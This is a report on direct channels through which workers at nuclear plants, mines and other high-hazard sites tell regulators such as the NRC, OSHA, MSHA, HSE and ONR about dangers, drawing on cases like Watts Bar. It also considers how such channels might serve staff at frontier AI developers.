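# Direct channels from workers to regulators at high-hazard sites, and their use for frontier AI developers

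## How workers' safety reports reach a regulator

Companies that run nuclear plants, chemical works and mines are legally responsible for running them safely, and a public regulator checks that they do. Workers who operate and repair the equipment often learn of a danger before the regulator does. A *direct channel* is any way for a worker to tell the regulator about a danger without going through the employer. Direct channels take two main forms. A *published contact route* is a hotline, form, address or named office that a regulator advertises to workers, such as the toll-free safety hotline of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A *resident inspector* is a regulator's employee who normally works at the regulated site, such as the NRC inspectors who keep offices at American nuclear power plants. Both forms could also be adapted for the companies that train the most capable AI models,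 whose staff may also see dangers but mostly have no comparable regulator to tell.

### A doubt in the control room

On 11 November 2015, operators at Watts Bar, a nuclear plant in Tennessee, were restarting the Unit 1 reactor after a maintenance outage. A valve repair was running late, and until it was finished they could not use the normal letdown path, the piping that removes water from the cooling system. Removing water helps keep the level steady in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the coolant under pressure. The operators said they doubted that they could control the level with a backup path alone. The outage control centre, the team that manages the shutdown schedule, urged them to keep going, and the shift manager told them to proceed. Over the next hour and twenty minutes, the water level rose out of control. The operators regained control of the level before it reached the alarm,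 using steps that no procedure covered. They recorded neither the rise nor the recovery in the plant's logs.

That account comes from the NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2020), a letter to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). TVA is the plant's *licensee*, the company licensed to run a regulated site. The NRC learned of the event in late November 2015 and did not name its source in its summary of the case. Plant staff entered the event in their own fault-tracking system only after the NRC began inspecting.

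Workers' reports did help prompt a wider review of the operations department. The NRC wrote in *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016), another letter to TVA, that the review resulted from its inspections and from allegations. The NRC uses *allegation* to mean a reported impropriety or inadequacy that nobody has yet verified. Operators feared retaliation, and the NRC concluded that the department had a *chilled work environment*, in which several people hold back safety concerns because they think raising them is discouraged.

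At that stage the NRC had found no serious safety violation. By 2020 it had listed twelve apparent violations, eleven of them involving possible deliberate misconduct. Several concerned incomplete or inaccurate information about the startup that TVA had kept or given to the NRC. These findings were preliminary, and TVA could still respond to them. TVA was eventually fined nearly $1 million, according to Exchange Monitor's *TVA Watts Bar Plant Slapped Near $1M Fine*.

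### The paths a report can take

The Watts Bar operators took their concerns to the supervisor, which was the shortest path and the only one that could have stopped the startup within minutes.

If a supervisor overrules a worker, the worker can next go to an employee concerns programme, an office inside the company but outside the worker's chain of command. Duke Energy, another American nuclear operator, takes concerns by telephone, email, post and online form. According to its *Nuclear Safety Concerns*, it also gives contract workers a form for reporting concerns when they finish a job. This is a sensible time to ask, because departing workers have less to lose. The programme is part of the licensee, so it is an alternative to the supervisor but not a direct channel to the regulator.

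The first way to report a concern outside the company is through the regulator's published contact details. According to an NRC brochure for workers, daytime calls to the agency's hotline reach an allegation coordinator in the regional office, and night calls go to an operations centre staffed around the clock. Workers can also write to the NRC or speak to any NRC employee, who must pass the concern on to a coordinator.

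Four other agencies run reporting routes comparable to the NRC's. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers workplaces in general and the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) covers mines. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is the general workplace regulator, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) oversees the nuclear industry, which has 37 licensed sites according to ONR's *About Us*.

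These agencies differ in what they learn about the caller. With an *anonymous report*, the regulator does not know who made it. A miner can telephone MSHA about a hazard without giving a name. ONR also accepts anonymous disclosures from nuclear workers, but warns that it usually cannot pursue them because it cannot ask the worker for evidence. With a *confidential report*, the regulator knows who made it but undertakes not to reveal their identity, within stated limits. HSE, for example, asks for a name and telephone number and keeps both from the business, according to *Tell us about a health and safety issue*.

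A report may lead to a *complaint inspection*, which a regulator begins because someone has reported a hazard. The regulator chooses other inspections, called programmed inspections, by schedule or risk. Mining law gives workers an unusually strong right to a complaint inspection. In *Hazardous Condition Complaints and Right to Request Inspections*, Stricklin and Merrifield (2010) reminded the industry that a miner or miners' representative can obtain an immediate inspection by sending MSHA a signed complaint, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a violation or an imminent danger exists. At OSHA, signing a complaint only makes an on-site inspection more likely, according to the agency's *File a Complaint*.

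Workers at American nuclear plants can report safety concerns to the regulator in person. Every plant has at least two resident inspectors, and taking allegations from employees is part of their job, according to the NRC. An operator at Watts Bar could have found one on site. Working so close to plant staff also creates a risk of *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the interests of the firms it oversees. For example, an inspector who has become friendly with the plant's managers might let a late repair pass without comment. The NRC therefore limits a posting to seven years and discourages inspectors from joining social activities with plant employees.

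The last path runs through a confidential third party, and the working examples come from transport. CIRAS, a British service, takes concerns from staff whose employers are members and passes them to the company without the worker's name, as CIRAS's *Report safety concerns confidentially* describes. The company then investigates. CIRAS has no regulatory power, but it promises to get the worker a response, and it sends anyone facing imminent danger to faster channels. NASA runs a similar service for American railways, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System. According to NASA's *C3RS Brochure*, workers can trust the agency because it has no interest in enforcement. A worker who fears both the employer and the inspector may well prefer such a body, though it cannot make the company act.

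### What workers know that inspectors miss

Regulators see only part of what happens at a site. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*, specialists make 10 to 25 routine inspections a year at each plant, in addition to the resident inspectors' daily work, and the agency chooses which plant activities to sample based on risk, past experience and its own rules. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Walking the Beat With a Nuclear Patrolman* (1996), an NRC official said of overseeing a plant, "You can't be on top of everything." Sampling works tolerably well for lasting problems, such as a corroded pipe, but much worse for things that people do briefly or hide.

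After the explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia in April 2010, families of the dead miners told a congressional committee about a shortcut called "bridging out", which meant wiring around the methane monitors on mining machines. They also described advance notice of inspections by the Mine Safety and Health Administration and retaliation against miners who raised safety issues. Stricklin and Merrifield report these points as testimony, not as findings. If the testimony was right, advance notice would have given the mine time to reconnect its monitors before a visit, and fear of retaliation would have kept miners from reporting the disconnected monitors.

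Falsified records can also defeat inspection, because inspectors rely on paperwork for work they did not watch. At Turkey Point, a nuclear plant in Florida, three mechanics willfully falsified records of the inspection and maintenance of a safety-related check valve, which lets fluid flow in only one direction. The file would have shown a finished job. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* records a proposed penalty of $150,000 in 2021 for this and a second matter. The case is weak evidence for direct channels in particular, because someone inside had to discover the falsification but did not necessarily have to report it to the regulator. The Florida Public Service Commission's *FPL Nuclear Operations Audit* credits the plant's owner, Florida Power & Light, with discovering falsified maintenance records in 2019.

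Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, can leave no trace. At Watts Bar, the water level returned to normal, the reactor went on to full operation, and the logs contained nothing that would have alerted an inspector. When the NRC began asking questions, it preliminarily found the licensee's account unreliable. A regulator that hears about a site only from its management has no independent way to notice such an omission. The control room crew were among the few people who could have corrected it.

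### Whether to tell the employer first

Even so, most of these regulators ask workers to start with the employer. The NRC (2017) encourages them to go to their own management first because the operator has the primary responsibility for safety and is most able to ensure it. OSHA's *Know Your Rights* gives a different reason, that the employer may be able to fix the problem quickly. HSE's *What you should do if you are concerned about your health* is for workers who have raised a concern and believe that the employer has failed to act. It says they can raise it again or contact HSE.

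Speed is a serious argument for raising a concern with a supervisor, who can shut a valve today. The NRC aims to finish evaluating a straightforward concern within six months, according to its *Backgrounder on Allegations*. It also often refers reports back to the employer. Its policy is to ask the licensee for a written evaluation whenever an allegation involves an overriding safety concern, and in other cases where that is possible and appropriate, after weighing any objection from the worker. When the danger is urgent, the NRC immediately asks the licensee to investigate and correct it. If a worker had called the hotline during the Watts Bar startup, the NRC would probably have called the plant's own management. Managers might have listened more closely to a regulator than to their own operators, but the same people would have been at the controls.

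The main arguments against raising a problem with the employer first are that the employer can more easily guess who later reported it to the regulator, and that a manager who wants to hide the problem has time to do so. HSE warns that a business may guess who made a report even when HSE shares no personal details. A worker who complained to a supervisor a few days before an inspection is the obvious suspect.

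Workers who raise concerns can face *retaliation*, which means dismissal, demotion or other harm for doing so. The NRC calls it discrimination. In 2017 a regional vice-president at Florida Power & Light removed a contractor's employee who had raised safety concerns, and the NRC later imposed a $232,000 penalty. The NRC refused the company credit for identifying the violation because the agency had found it through its own allegation programme. An internal complaint would have had to go up through an organisation in which the offender held a senior post.

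Internal programmes can also fail. In its 2016 letter on Watts Bar, the NRC questioned whether the employee concerns programme had been effective, and found that management had not fully acted on warnings from that programme and other sources. At the time, TVA was still under an NRC order meant to confirm its commitments on similar earlier problems at its three nuclear stations.

Regulators differ on whether workers should try their employer first. The NRC lets a worker come to it directly at any time, though its staff will typically ask whether the worker has spoken to a supervisor and, if not, why. The worker doesn't need to have an answer. ONR says workers can approach a *prescribed body*, the British legal term for an outside recipient of whistleblowers' reports, when going to the employer would not be appropriate. The MSHA procedure that Stricklin and Merrifield set out includes no request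 to try the mine operator first.

The advice to begin with the employer makes sense when the supervisor does not know about the hazard, which may well be true of most hazards. But a worker whose supervisor has chosen to accept the hazard gains little from repeating the objection to the person who has just overruled it. If workers can go directly to the regulator without conditions, the regulator will receive some reports that a foreman could have settled. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, because the regulator cannot tell in advance which kind of supervisor a caller has.

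### Workplaces without such a regulator

*Frontier AI developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also employ people who may see a danger before anyone outside does. An engineer might know that colleagues cut a safety test short, or that a published account leaves out a bad result. That engineer can tell a supervisor and may have an internal programme to turn to, but it is less clear where to report outside the company. Some AI laws now provide for reports to public authorities, but most developers have no regulator that licenses their work, keeps inspectors on site and can suspend the licence. A call to the NRC carries weight largely because the NRC has those powers. Without them, a hotline for AI staff would be more like CIRAS, which can receive reports and pass them on while the company decides what to do. It is not yet known how much a direct channel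 can achieve without such powers, or which powers a government would have to create to make one work.

Building a channel from workers to a regulator involves much the same tasks, in much the same order, for a reactor or an AI developer. Workers have to know about the channel and trust it enough to use it. The regulator has to check reports while protecting the reporter's name, and deter retaliation or respond when it happens. It also has to decide whether to station resident inspectors at the site, and find a way to tell whether these measures improve safety. For AI, the first step is to establish which channels staff can use today. The next is to determine how far an *embedded evaluator*, a member of an outside organisation who works inside a developer to assess its safety, could stand in for a resident inspector. Both questions have to be settled before anyone can say what a purpose-built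 channel should contain.

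## Publishing a contact route that workers will use

A regulator that opens a contact route has to decide who answers, what workers may report, whether they can stay anonymous, and which reports require it to send an inspector. It also has to tell workers about the route before they have anything to report, because few people will look for a hotline during a dispute with a supervisor. The NRC therefore requires every licensee to post notices of the NRC's hotline at its site.

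### The notice on the way to work

The notice, Form 3 ("Notice to Employees"), is a set of questions and answers about the NRC's role, employees' responsibilities and how to report a safety concern or a violation. The November 2022 edition lists the NRC's hotline, an email address and the addresses of its four regional offices (NRC, 2022).

The posting rule is in *Posting of notices to workers*, in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. Licensees must post the form prominently, in enough places that people see it on their way to or from the work it covers. They must replace defaced or altered copies and post any new edition within 30 days of receiving it from the NRC. Companies that have applied for a specific licence must also post the form, so workers can learn about the hotline before the NRC approves the licence.

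Licensees must also post proposed fines, orders, and notices of violation involving radiological working conditions within two working days of the NRC issuing them. Each document must stay up for at least five working days or until the company has corrected the violation, whichever is later. This probably helps the hotline as well, since a worker who sees that the NRC has penalised the plant has some reason to think that a call might lead to something. For bulky documents such as operating procedures, a licensee can instead post a short note saying where workers can read them, but it must post Form 3 and notices of violation themselves.

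The wording of the form matters as much as its position. In a 2012 edition, the NRC only encouraged workers to raise a concern with the licensee first. In a brochure on reporting, the NRC "expects" that they normally will have done so, which a nervous reader could easily mistake for a condition for contacting the NRC. On the form, the NRC also advises people who prefer to write to say clearly that they want its Allegation Program to consider the concern, because this helps the agency protect their identity. Workers who have never read the form are unlikely to think of adding this.

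A posted notice works for people who walk past it, but does much less for a contractor who repairs plant equipment in a workshop fifty miles away. The rule covers where the form hangs but not its language, so a licensee could comply fully even if some of its workers cannot read the form. Notices also go out of date. The current edition is dated September 2024, but the NRC (2025) did not announce it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, until April 2025. Licensees have 30 days to post a new form after receiving it, so an old telephone number can lawfully stay on the wall for some time.

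### What a signature adds to an OSHA complaint

OSHA covers far more workplaces than its inspectors could visit, so it has to decide which complaints warrant a visit. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, its instructions to staff, divides complaints into formal and non-formal. A formal complaint is written and signed by a current employee or an employees' representative, and alleges that a violation or an imminent danger exposes employees to harm. Almost every other complaint is non-formal, including any made by telephone. An online complaint is also non-formal unless a current employee gives a name and ticks a box that serves as an electronic signature, so ticking that box can affect whether an inspector visits.

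OSHA normally inspects after a valid formal complaint if it has reasonable grounds to believe the violation or danger exists. For serious hazards, the inspection normally begins within five working days. If OSHA decides not to inspect, it must explain why in writing and tell the worker how to have the decision reviewed. If the complaint was non-formal, OSHA tells the person who made it about a refusal only "if possible", and the manual gives them no right to a review.

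Even when a complaint is unsigned, OSHA normally inspects if it describes a hazard that could cause serious harm. Other grounds for inspection include a hazard the agency is already targeting in an enforcement campaign and an employer's recent history of wilful or repeated violations. In many industries, a report that a worker under 18 faces a serious hazard is also enough. A signature therefore matters most for moderate hazards at companies with an ordinary record.

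OSHA handles the remaining complaints through an *inquiry*, without visiting the site. If a warehouse worker calls about bad lighting on a staircase, for example, OSHA contacts the employer, describes the complaint and follows up with a letter. It asks the employer to investigate, fix any problem and reply within five working days, ideally with measurements or photographs. It also asks the employer to post the letter where all employees can read it and return a signed certificate confirming this. OSHA then passes the employer's answer to the worker, who can point out any errors, such as a photograph of new lamps on a different staircase.

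If a current employee puts that objection in writing and signs it, the complaint becomes formal. OSHA will also schedule an inspection if the employer does not reply or replies inadequately, and it may not close the complaint until it has verified that the employer has removed the hazard.

The inquiry takes few resources and can be quick, so it suits hazards like a dark staircase. But it gives the employer about a week's warning, and checking the employer's answer depends mainly on a worker being willing to come forward a second time. Posting the letter helps, because colleagues uninvolved in the complaint can also see what the employer is supposed to have fixed.

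OSHA has changed its policy on signatures at least once. According to Oregon OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, federal OSHA dropped the distinction between formal and non-formal complaints in 1996 and sorted them only by whether they led to an inspection or an inquiry. Federal OSHA later restored the distinction.

Asking for a signature discourages frivolous complaints and gives the inspector someone to call for details, but it is hardest on the workers who are most afraid. OSHA makes it easier for them in two ways. It withholds a worker's name from the employer on request, whether or not the complaint is formal. A worker can also obtain an inspection by having someone else sign, such as a union, a lawyer, a spouse, a social worker or a member of the clergy, as long as the worker has generally asked for or approved the complaint.

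A worker who resigned last week over a hazard can no longer make a formal complaint, even though their knowledge is fresh and their former employer has less power over them. OSHA can still inspect based on their report if the hazard sounds serious enough.

### Mines, where almost every complaint leads to an investigation

Section 103(g) of the Mine Act gives miners the stronger right that Stricklin and Merrifield described. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US law, the notice must be written and signed, and the mine operator must get a copy by the time of the inspection. The operator's copy leaves out the name of the person who gave the notice.

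In practice MSHA asks for less. Under its *Hazardous Condition Complaint Procedures Handbook* (2020), a section 103(g) complaint is any report of an imminent danger or a violation from someone the agency can identify as a miner or a miners' representative. If a miner reports orally, MSHA staff write the complaint down in words as close as possible to the miner's own. Miners therefore don't have to draft a legal notice at the end of a shift, which few of them could do.

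MSHA also evaluates and investigates anonymous complaints, and complaints from people who are not miners, in the same way as section 103(g) complaints. However, only miners and representatives who identify themselves are entitled to hear the findings and to ask for a review if MSHA issues no citation.

How quickly MSHA responds to a complaint depends on the danger. If the complaint suggests an imminent danger, an inspector tells the operator to investigate at once and then travels to the mine as soon as possible. If the hazard is serious but not imminent, the inspector goes as soon as possible without warning the operator. The lack of warning matters because, according to the families of the Upper Big Branch miners, mines received advance notice of inspections. A minor matter, such as an out-of-date fire extinguisher record, can wait for the next regular inspection if a district manager or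 assistant manager agrees. One of those managers must also approve any decision not to investigate at all.

OSHA therefore usually raises small problems with the employer by telephone or letter, while MSHA, which already inspects mines on a schedule, can add them to the list for an inspector's next visit. A regulator without regular inspections would have to either make a special trip for each small problem, such as a loose handrail, or send the employer an inquiry as OSHA does.

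Miners can reach MSHA at any hour through its website or its National Contact Center. A customer service representative records the complaint and alerts the MSHA district responsible for the mine. Outside office hours, the representative calls down a list of telephone numbers that each district must keep up to date. An authorised inspector then judges how serious the complaint is, because the agency considers that this requires specialist knowledge. This division of work is sensible, since a call centre can stay open all night more easily than an inspection office can, but it makes the handling of night-time complaints depend on the district's list being current.

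Instead of telephoning, a miners' representative can give written notice of a violation or danger to an inspector who is already at the mine, before or during the inspection. A miner can do this where there is no representative.

### Choosing the right office in Britain

Under British law, HSE and ONR are *prescribed persons*, the official recipients described earlier as prescribed bodies. A worker who reports wrongdoing to the right one and meets certain legal tests makes a *protected disclosure*. The law then protects the worker against retaliation, but it does not give them a right to an inspection.

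For nuclear matters, ONR says the report must be in the public interest, so a personal grievance does not qualify. It must also concern something ONR regulates and fall into a recognised category, such as a health and safety danger, a criminal offence, environmental damage or a deliberate cover-up. ONR gives the example of an unreported radiological release on a nuclear site. It also asks for supporting evidence, which helps it decide whether it can act but could discourage a worker who has seen something alarming and has no document to prove it.

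ONR accepts disclosures from a wider range of people, including former workers and those in the supply chain. *Whistleblowing*, ONR's procedure for handling disclosures, counts independent contractors, agency workers and trainees as nuclear industry workers. A subcontractor's welder who has worked at several plants may notice bad practice at one because he has seen the others. Under ONR's definition, he can report it even after his contract ends.

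ONR has a separate route, open to anyone, for raising a "concern" about a workplace matter it regulates. A worker therefore has to choose between two forms, and may not understand the legal consequences of the choice. ONR suggests that workers who are unsure contact Protect, an independent whistleblowing charity, for advice. ONR promises people who make a disclosure a named point of contact, regular updates and news of the outcome, but warns that it may not be able to describe what action it took.

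Workers may also contact the wrong regulator. The British government's *Whistleblowing* guidance, updated in November 2025, lists the prescribed persons and tells workers to make sure they have chosen the correct one. But a scaffolder who has always called HSE about unsafe platforms might do the same at a nuclear site, where ONR regulates health and safety instead. American agencies do more to get reports to the right place. Any NRC or MSHA employee can receive a report, and MSHA managers must promptly pass complaints outside their remit to the appropriate agency. This seems the better arrangement because officials, unlike most workers, know the boundaries between agencies.

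The table compares what each route asks of the worker with what the worker can expect in return.

| Route | Who can use it | What the regulator asks for | When the regulator visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC hotline, email or any employee | Anyone | Written reports should mention the Allegation Program | The NRC decides, and often asks the licensee to look into the concern |
| OSHA complaint | Anyone, but only current employees and their representatives can make it formal | A signature for a formal complaint | Normally after a valid formal complaint or a report of a serious hazard |
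| MSHA hazard complaint | Anyone, with extra rights for miners and their representatives | A name, if the miner wants to hear the findings or seek a review | After nearly any alleged hazard or violation, though minor ones can wait for the next inspection |
| HSE report | Workers and the public | A name and telephone number, which HSE keeps from the business | HSE decides |
| ONR protected disclosure | Current and former nuclear workers, including the supply chain | Supporting evidence and, in most cases, contact details | ONR decides |

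### Chemical plants and cash rewards

The reporting rules for American chemical plants have been less settled. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) amended its Risk Management Program rule, which covers sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. The amended rule required operators to set up a process for employees to report hazards, anonymously if they chose, to the operator, the EPA or both. The EPA later proposed to undo parts of the rule. Miners' right to an inspection is more secure because Congress wrote it into a statute, which an agency cannot repeal.

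Chinese authorities pay cash rewards to insiders who report workplace hazards, whereas the American and British routes described above offer workers protection but no money.

The case for paying workers who report is strongest for those whom employment protection helps least. A contract worker whose job ends with the project gains little from a right to get that job back, and may go months without wages before a court or agency rules on a dismissal. A reward can arrive sooner and also gives workers a reason to find out about the contact route.

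Paying workers for reports also creates problems. The regulator has to know whom to pay, which is awkward if the worker wants to stay anonymous. If the reward grows with the employer's fine, a worker can profit by waiting for a small leak to become a large one. A worker might also avoid telling a foreman who could fix the hazard that afternoon, because someone else could then claim the money or the hazard would be gone before an inspector arrived. A modest fixed payment for each confirmed hazard would remove the incentive to wait for a bigger fine, but workers would still be tempted to bypass the foreman. Such a payment is probably most worth trying in industries that rely heavily on short-term contractors.

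### What the numbers of reports reveal

A regulator can see whether a notice is on the wall, but has to ask workers to find out whether they have read it. The answers may differ between permanent staff, contractors and people who work in a second language. Counting reports is easier than asking workers, but the count is much harder to interpret.

Since April 2017, British prescribed persons have had to publish a yearly account of the disclosures they receive, as the Bank of England's *Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) Regulations 2017* explains. The account is due within six months of the end of the reporting period. They must also state how many disclosures led to further action and summarise that action, according to The Pensions Regulator's *Whistleblowing disclosures*.

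Regulators receive very different numbers of reports. The Pensions Regulator, which oversees workplace pensions, counted 12 qualifying disclosures in the year to March 2026. Over the same period the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, reviewed 1,375 whistleblowing reports, according to its *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026). The two regulators oversee very different numbers of people, and The Pensions Regulator counted only reports that met the legal definition of a disclosure, so the gap doesn't measure how willing workers are to report. The FCA also credits whistleblowers' information with 523 instances of direct action. This figure is more informative than the number of reports, because workers deciding whether to report want to know whether anything happens afterwards.

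Safety regulators' figures are also hard to use. Ireland's Health and Safety Authority received 96 reports in 2025 as a prescribed recipient of workers' disclosures, according to its *Annual Report of Protected Disclosures 2025*. ONR says in its annual report for 2025/26 that it responded to 765 enquiries, 26 per cent more than the year before. But that total combines concerns and complaints with freedom of information requests, parliamentary questions and general enquiries. The rise could therefore come entirely from journalists and campaigners, even if nuclear workers reported less than before.

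The Bank of England notes that these published reports must not identify the worker or the employer concerned. This is a sensible protection, especially at small firms, but it means that only the regulator can compare how many reports workers make at each workplace. A useful internal count would give reports per thousand workers at each site, and separate contractors from direct employees. If contractors do half the work at a plant but make almost none of the reports, they probably do not know about the route or do not trust it.

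### Signs of a route that exists only on paper

The easiest way to test a contact route is to use it. A regulator can have someone call its hotline at two on a Sunday morning and time how long it takes to reach an inspector. An official who checks the number only during office hours could miss an out-of-date list of night contacts for years, and a night-shift worker who needs help might be the first to discover the problem.

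An inspector can next walk around the site to check whether workers know about the contact route. Notices that hang only in the main office, or only in English at a site where many people speak Spanish, suggest that the operator has complied with the rule without informing the workforce. The inspector can also ask people leaving a shift whom they would call about a danger their supervisor had dismissed. Asking cleaners and scaffolders as well as permanent staff is useful, because contractors may have had only a short induction and may assume the hotline is for somebody else.

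Workers also have little reason to risk reporting if the rules let a regulator close any report without a visit, an explanation or a second opinion. OSHA's written refusals and MSHA's requirement for a manager's approval do not guarantee a good decision, but they make it harder for a busy office to let a report lapse.

A site that produces no reports may have no serious hazards, or its workers may fear for their jobs or have never heard of the hotline. Inspectors' own findings can help distinguish these cases. If they find that a machine used by thirty people has been missing a guard for a year, and nobody ever called, the lack of complaints is a reason to inspect that site more closely.

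## Receiving a report and protecting the worker's identity

Suppose a technician at a nuclear plant calls the NRC to report that a backup cooling pump has been vibrating badly for weeks, and that a supervisor has signed the record of a pump test that nobody carried out. The NRC would treat the call as one allegation containing two concerns, and would probably handle the two differently. Its staff would follow *Management of Allegations* (2024), an NRC directive that covers the process from the first call to the final letter.

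### From the first call to the review board

A concern doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness or proof, whichever NRC employee takes the call. Staff can even open an allegation based on a newspaper article or a social media post. They do not accept information "off the record", so even if a worker only wants to sound out an official, the agency will record what they say and act on it.

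The NRC does not count a problem as an allegation if plant staff mention it in a routine official conversation, or if the plant has already entered it in its own system for correcting faults. Either becomes an allegation if the worker says that the plant is handling it badly. A technician who mentions a faulty pump to an inspector in passing may therefore not have made an allegation, but would make one by adding that managers have ignored it for weeks.

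The NRC employee who takes a worker's call should pass the details to an allegation coordinator within five calendar days and keep no copy. The two of them and the employee's supervisor first consider whether the call raises an *overriding safety issue*, the NRC's term for a possible threat to the public that is immediate, significant or both. If it does, managers can contact the plant at once. If not, staff generally wait until a review board has met before checking whether the concern is true or mentioning it to the licensee. The wait helps protect the worker, because an inspector who immediately asked the plant about the concern might reveal who raised it.

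The board normally meets within 30 calendar days after the agency receives the report. It consists of a senior manager, the coordinator and at least one other person from the responsible office. Because the technician has also described a false test record, a lawyer and someone from the NRC's Office of Investigations should attend. The board judges how much each concern matters for safety, decides who will look into it and estimates how long that will take.

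If the NRC knows who made the report, it normally sends an acknowledgement letter within the same 30 days. The letter restates the concerns, which lets the technician correct any errors, such as a misidentified pump. It also explains how far the agency can protect the worker's identity.

The regulator first judges urgency largely from how the caller describes the problem. If a worker plays down a hazard such as a failing pump, the regulator may leave it for thirty days when it should have called the plant that afternoon.

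### Inspecting, investigating or asking the licensee

For the vibrating pump, the board could send an inspector or have an NRC engineer review the maintenance records. The false test record may be *wrongdoing*, meaning a violation that is deliberate or results from careless disregard of the rules. The board can pass suspected wrongdoing to the Office of Investigations, whose agents interview witnesses and collect documents. The agents do preliminary work during a 90-day evaluation phase and then, if the case continues, estimate when they will finish. A full investigation can take up to a year.

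The board can also refer the concern back to the licensee, in what the NRC calls a *request for information*. This can be quick, because the company has staff, equipment and records at hand. The plant's engineers could measure the pump's vibration the same day, while an NRC specialist might have to travel from a regional office. The agency also learns something about how the company treats its workers' concerns.

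The saving has two drawbacks. A letter about one pump may narrow the source of the report to the few people who work on it. The company also judges itself, and a manager who has tolerated the vibration for weeks has an obvious reason to find it tolerable again.

Critics have pressed the NRC on this for years. In 2009 POGO, the Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, objected to a policy of referring "as many allegations as possible" to licensees and wanted the agency to refer as few as possible. The NRC still favours asking the company, but its review boards should generally not do so in any of these situations:

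- The request could not give enough detail without exposing the worker, unless the worker accepts that risk.
- The company could use what it learns from the request to undermine an investigation or inspection.
- The allegation concerns senior managers, or the people who would normally receive the request.
- The information came from another government agency that does not want the licensee to have it.

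The board also considers the worker's views and how well the licensee has answered earlier requests. Staff should make all reasonable efforts to tell the worker before sending a request. Under these rules, staff would probably not tell the company about the report of a false test record, at least until investigators had interviewed the supervisor. The decision about the pump is less clear and might depend on how many people had noticed the vibration.

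When the NRC writes to the licensee, it leaves out the worker's name and any details that could identify them, and keeps the letter out of its public files. It asks the licensee to use reviewers who are qualified and independent of the matter. If the licensee interviews employees or checks a sample of equipment, it has to explain its questions and how it decided how many people to interview or items to check.

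NRC staff then have to verify some part of the company's answer themselves. They may inspect the pump, or they may only confirm that a procedure the company cites exists and applies. Confirming the procedure would expose an invented document, but it would miss that an engineer had measured the vibration while the pump was running at half speed. For an important concern, it seems the agency should want at least an independent measurement.

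None of the four restrictions applies to an overriding safety issue. In that case, the NRC normally telephones the licensee, confirms the request in writing and tries to tell the worker, but doesn't wait for a reply. Putting safety first is hard to dispute when a reactor may be in danger, but workers with the most urgent reports therefore have the least control over what happens to them.

Whether the NRC inspects or asks the licensee also depends on how many inspectors it has. According to *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, a CNN report on the agency's reorganisation (Nilsen, 2026), NRC officials proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40 per cent. The proposal was not specifically about allegations, but a board with fewer inspectors to send would have more reason to write to the licensee instead.

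### The closure letter

If a case is still open after six months, the board normally meets again and then meets about every four months. It can skip these meetings when only an investigation remains and no technical question is open. The worker should receive a status letter at least every 180 days.

Before closing an allegation, NRC staff must reach a conclusion on each concern or record that they had too little information to do so. A manager reviews their reasoning. The worker then receives a closure letter explaining what the agency examined and concluded. If the agency relied on the licensee's answer, staff should describe that answer and their own checks separately, so the worker can see which checks the agency made itself. Letters about security weaknesses give less detail, and those about the most sensitive weaknesses only repeat the concern.

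A worker who thinks the NRC reached the wrong conclusion can write back. The board then has to meet again, and the agency normally replies within 30 days. This is a useful safeguard because the worker may be the only person outside the company who can tell that its engineers tested the wrong pump.

Some cases take much longer than six months. In mid-2026, the site counts in the NRC's *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* added up to 81 open allegations about operating reactors from sources outside the agency. At least two of them, both about the Clinton plant in Illinois, dated from 2024 or earlier. Delay is a particular problem for contract workers, who may have left the site by the time anyone has a follow-up question.

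### What the national figures count

The NRC received between 170 and 270 allegations a year from 2020 to 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024. Most allegations contain one to three concerns. The number of allegations fell 3 per cent, from 268 in 2023 to 261 in 2024, while the number of concerns fell 12 per cent.

As well as workers' reports, those totals include reports from members of the public, suspected violations that NRC inspectors noticed themselves, and suspected wrongdoing that licensees reported officially. These licensee reports made up 48 per cent of all wrongdoing concerns in 2024.

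The totals also leave out some reports. Thirty-nine states regulate many users of radioactive material themselves under agreements with the NRC, and the agency passes reports about those users to the state without counting them as allegations. The NRC and its state partners reviewed 13 of these state programmes in 2024 and found that they had received 182 allegations in a year. The reviewers examined 85 of them and concluded that the states had responded promptly and protected the names of the people who reported.

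Over the five years, the NRC substantiated about 22 per cent of concerns about reactors and about 47 per cent of concerns about materials licensees, which handle radioactive material outside reactors and range from fuel factories to hospitals. The gap may be partly because the materials figures include complaints about radioactive products sold online, such as gunsights, and an official can check a web listing much more easily than a disputed conversation in a control room.

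The rates vary considerably from year to year. Between 2023 and 2024, the rate fell from 26 to 18 per cent for reactors and from 56 to 39 per cent for materials licensees, though some of the 2024 materials concerns were still open when the NRC published the figures.

Some of the other 82 per cent of reports may have been accurate. Under the NRC directive, a concern can be unsubstantiated even when the worker is right about the facts. For example, if a pump vibrates as reported but remains within its safe limits, the closure letter should acknowledge the vibration and explain why the NRC found no inadequacy. Staff can also close a concern because they have too little information to decide whether the worker was right. And when a worker and employer settle a retaliation complaint through mediation, the NRC does not investigate it.

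A substantiated concern does not always lead to a penalty. The NRC can find that a workplace discourages people from raising safety concerns, as it did in 2024 at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, but no regulation makes that condition a violation in itself. The NRC's *Statistics on Allegations* has separate tables for substantiated allegations and for those "substantiated with regulatory response". The substantiation rate also counts a trivial labelling error the same as a disabled emergency pump, so it is a poor measure of how much danger workers' reports have removed.

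National figures for 2025 are harder to find. The NRC's *Allegations Annual Reports* index, updated in July 2025, ends with the 2024 edition. The agency's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* has counts for individual sites up to September 2026, but no national total or substantiation rate.

### Anonymous and confidential reports

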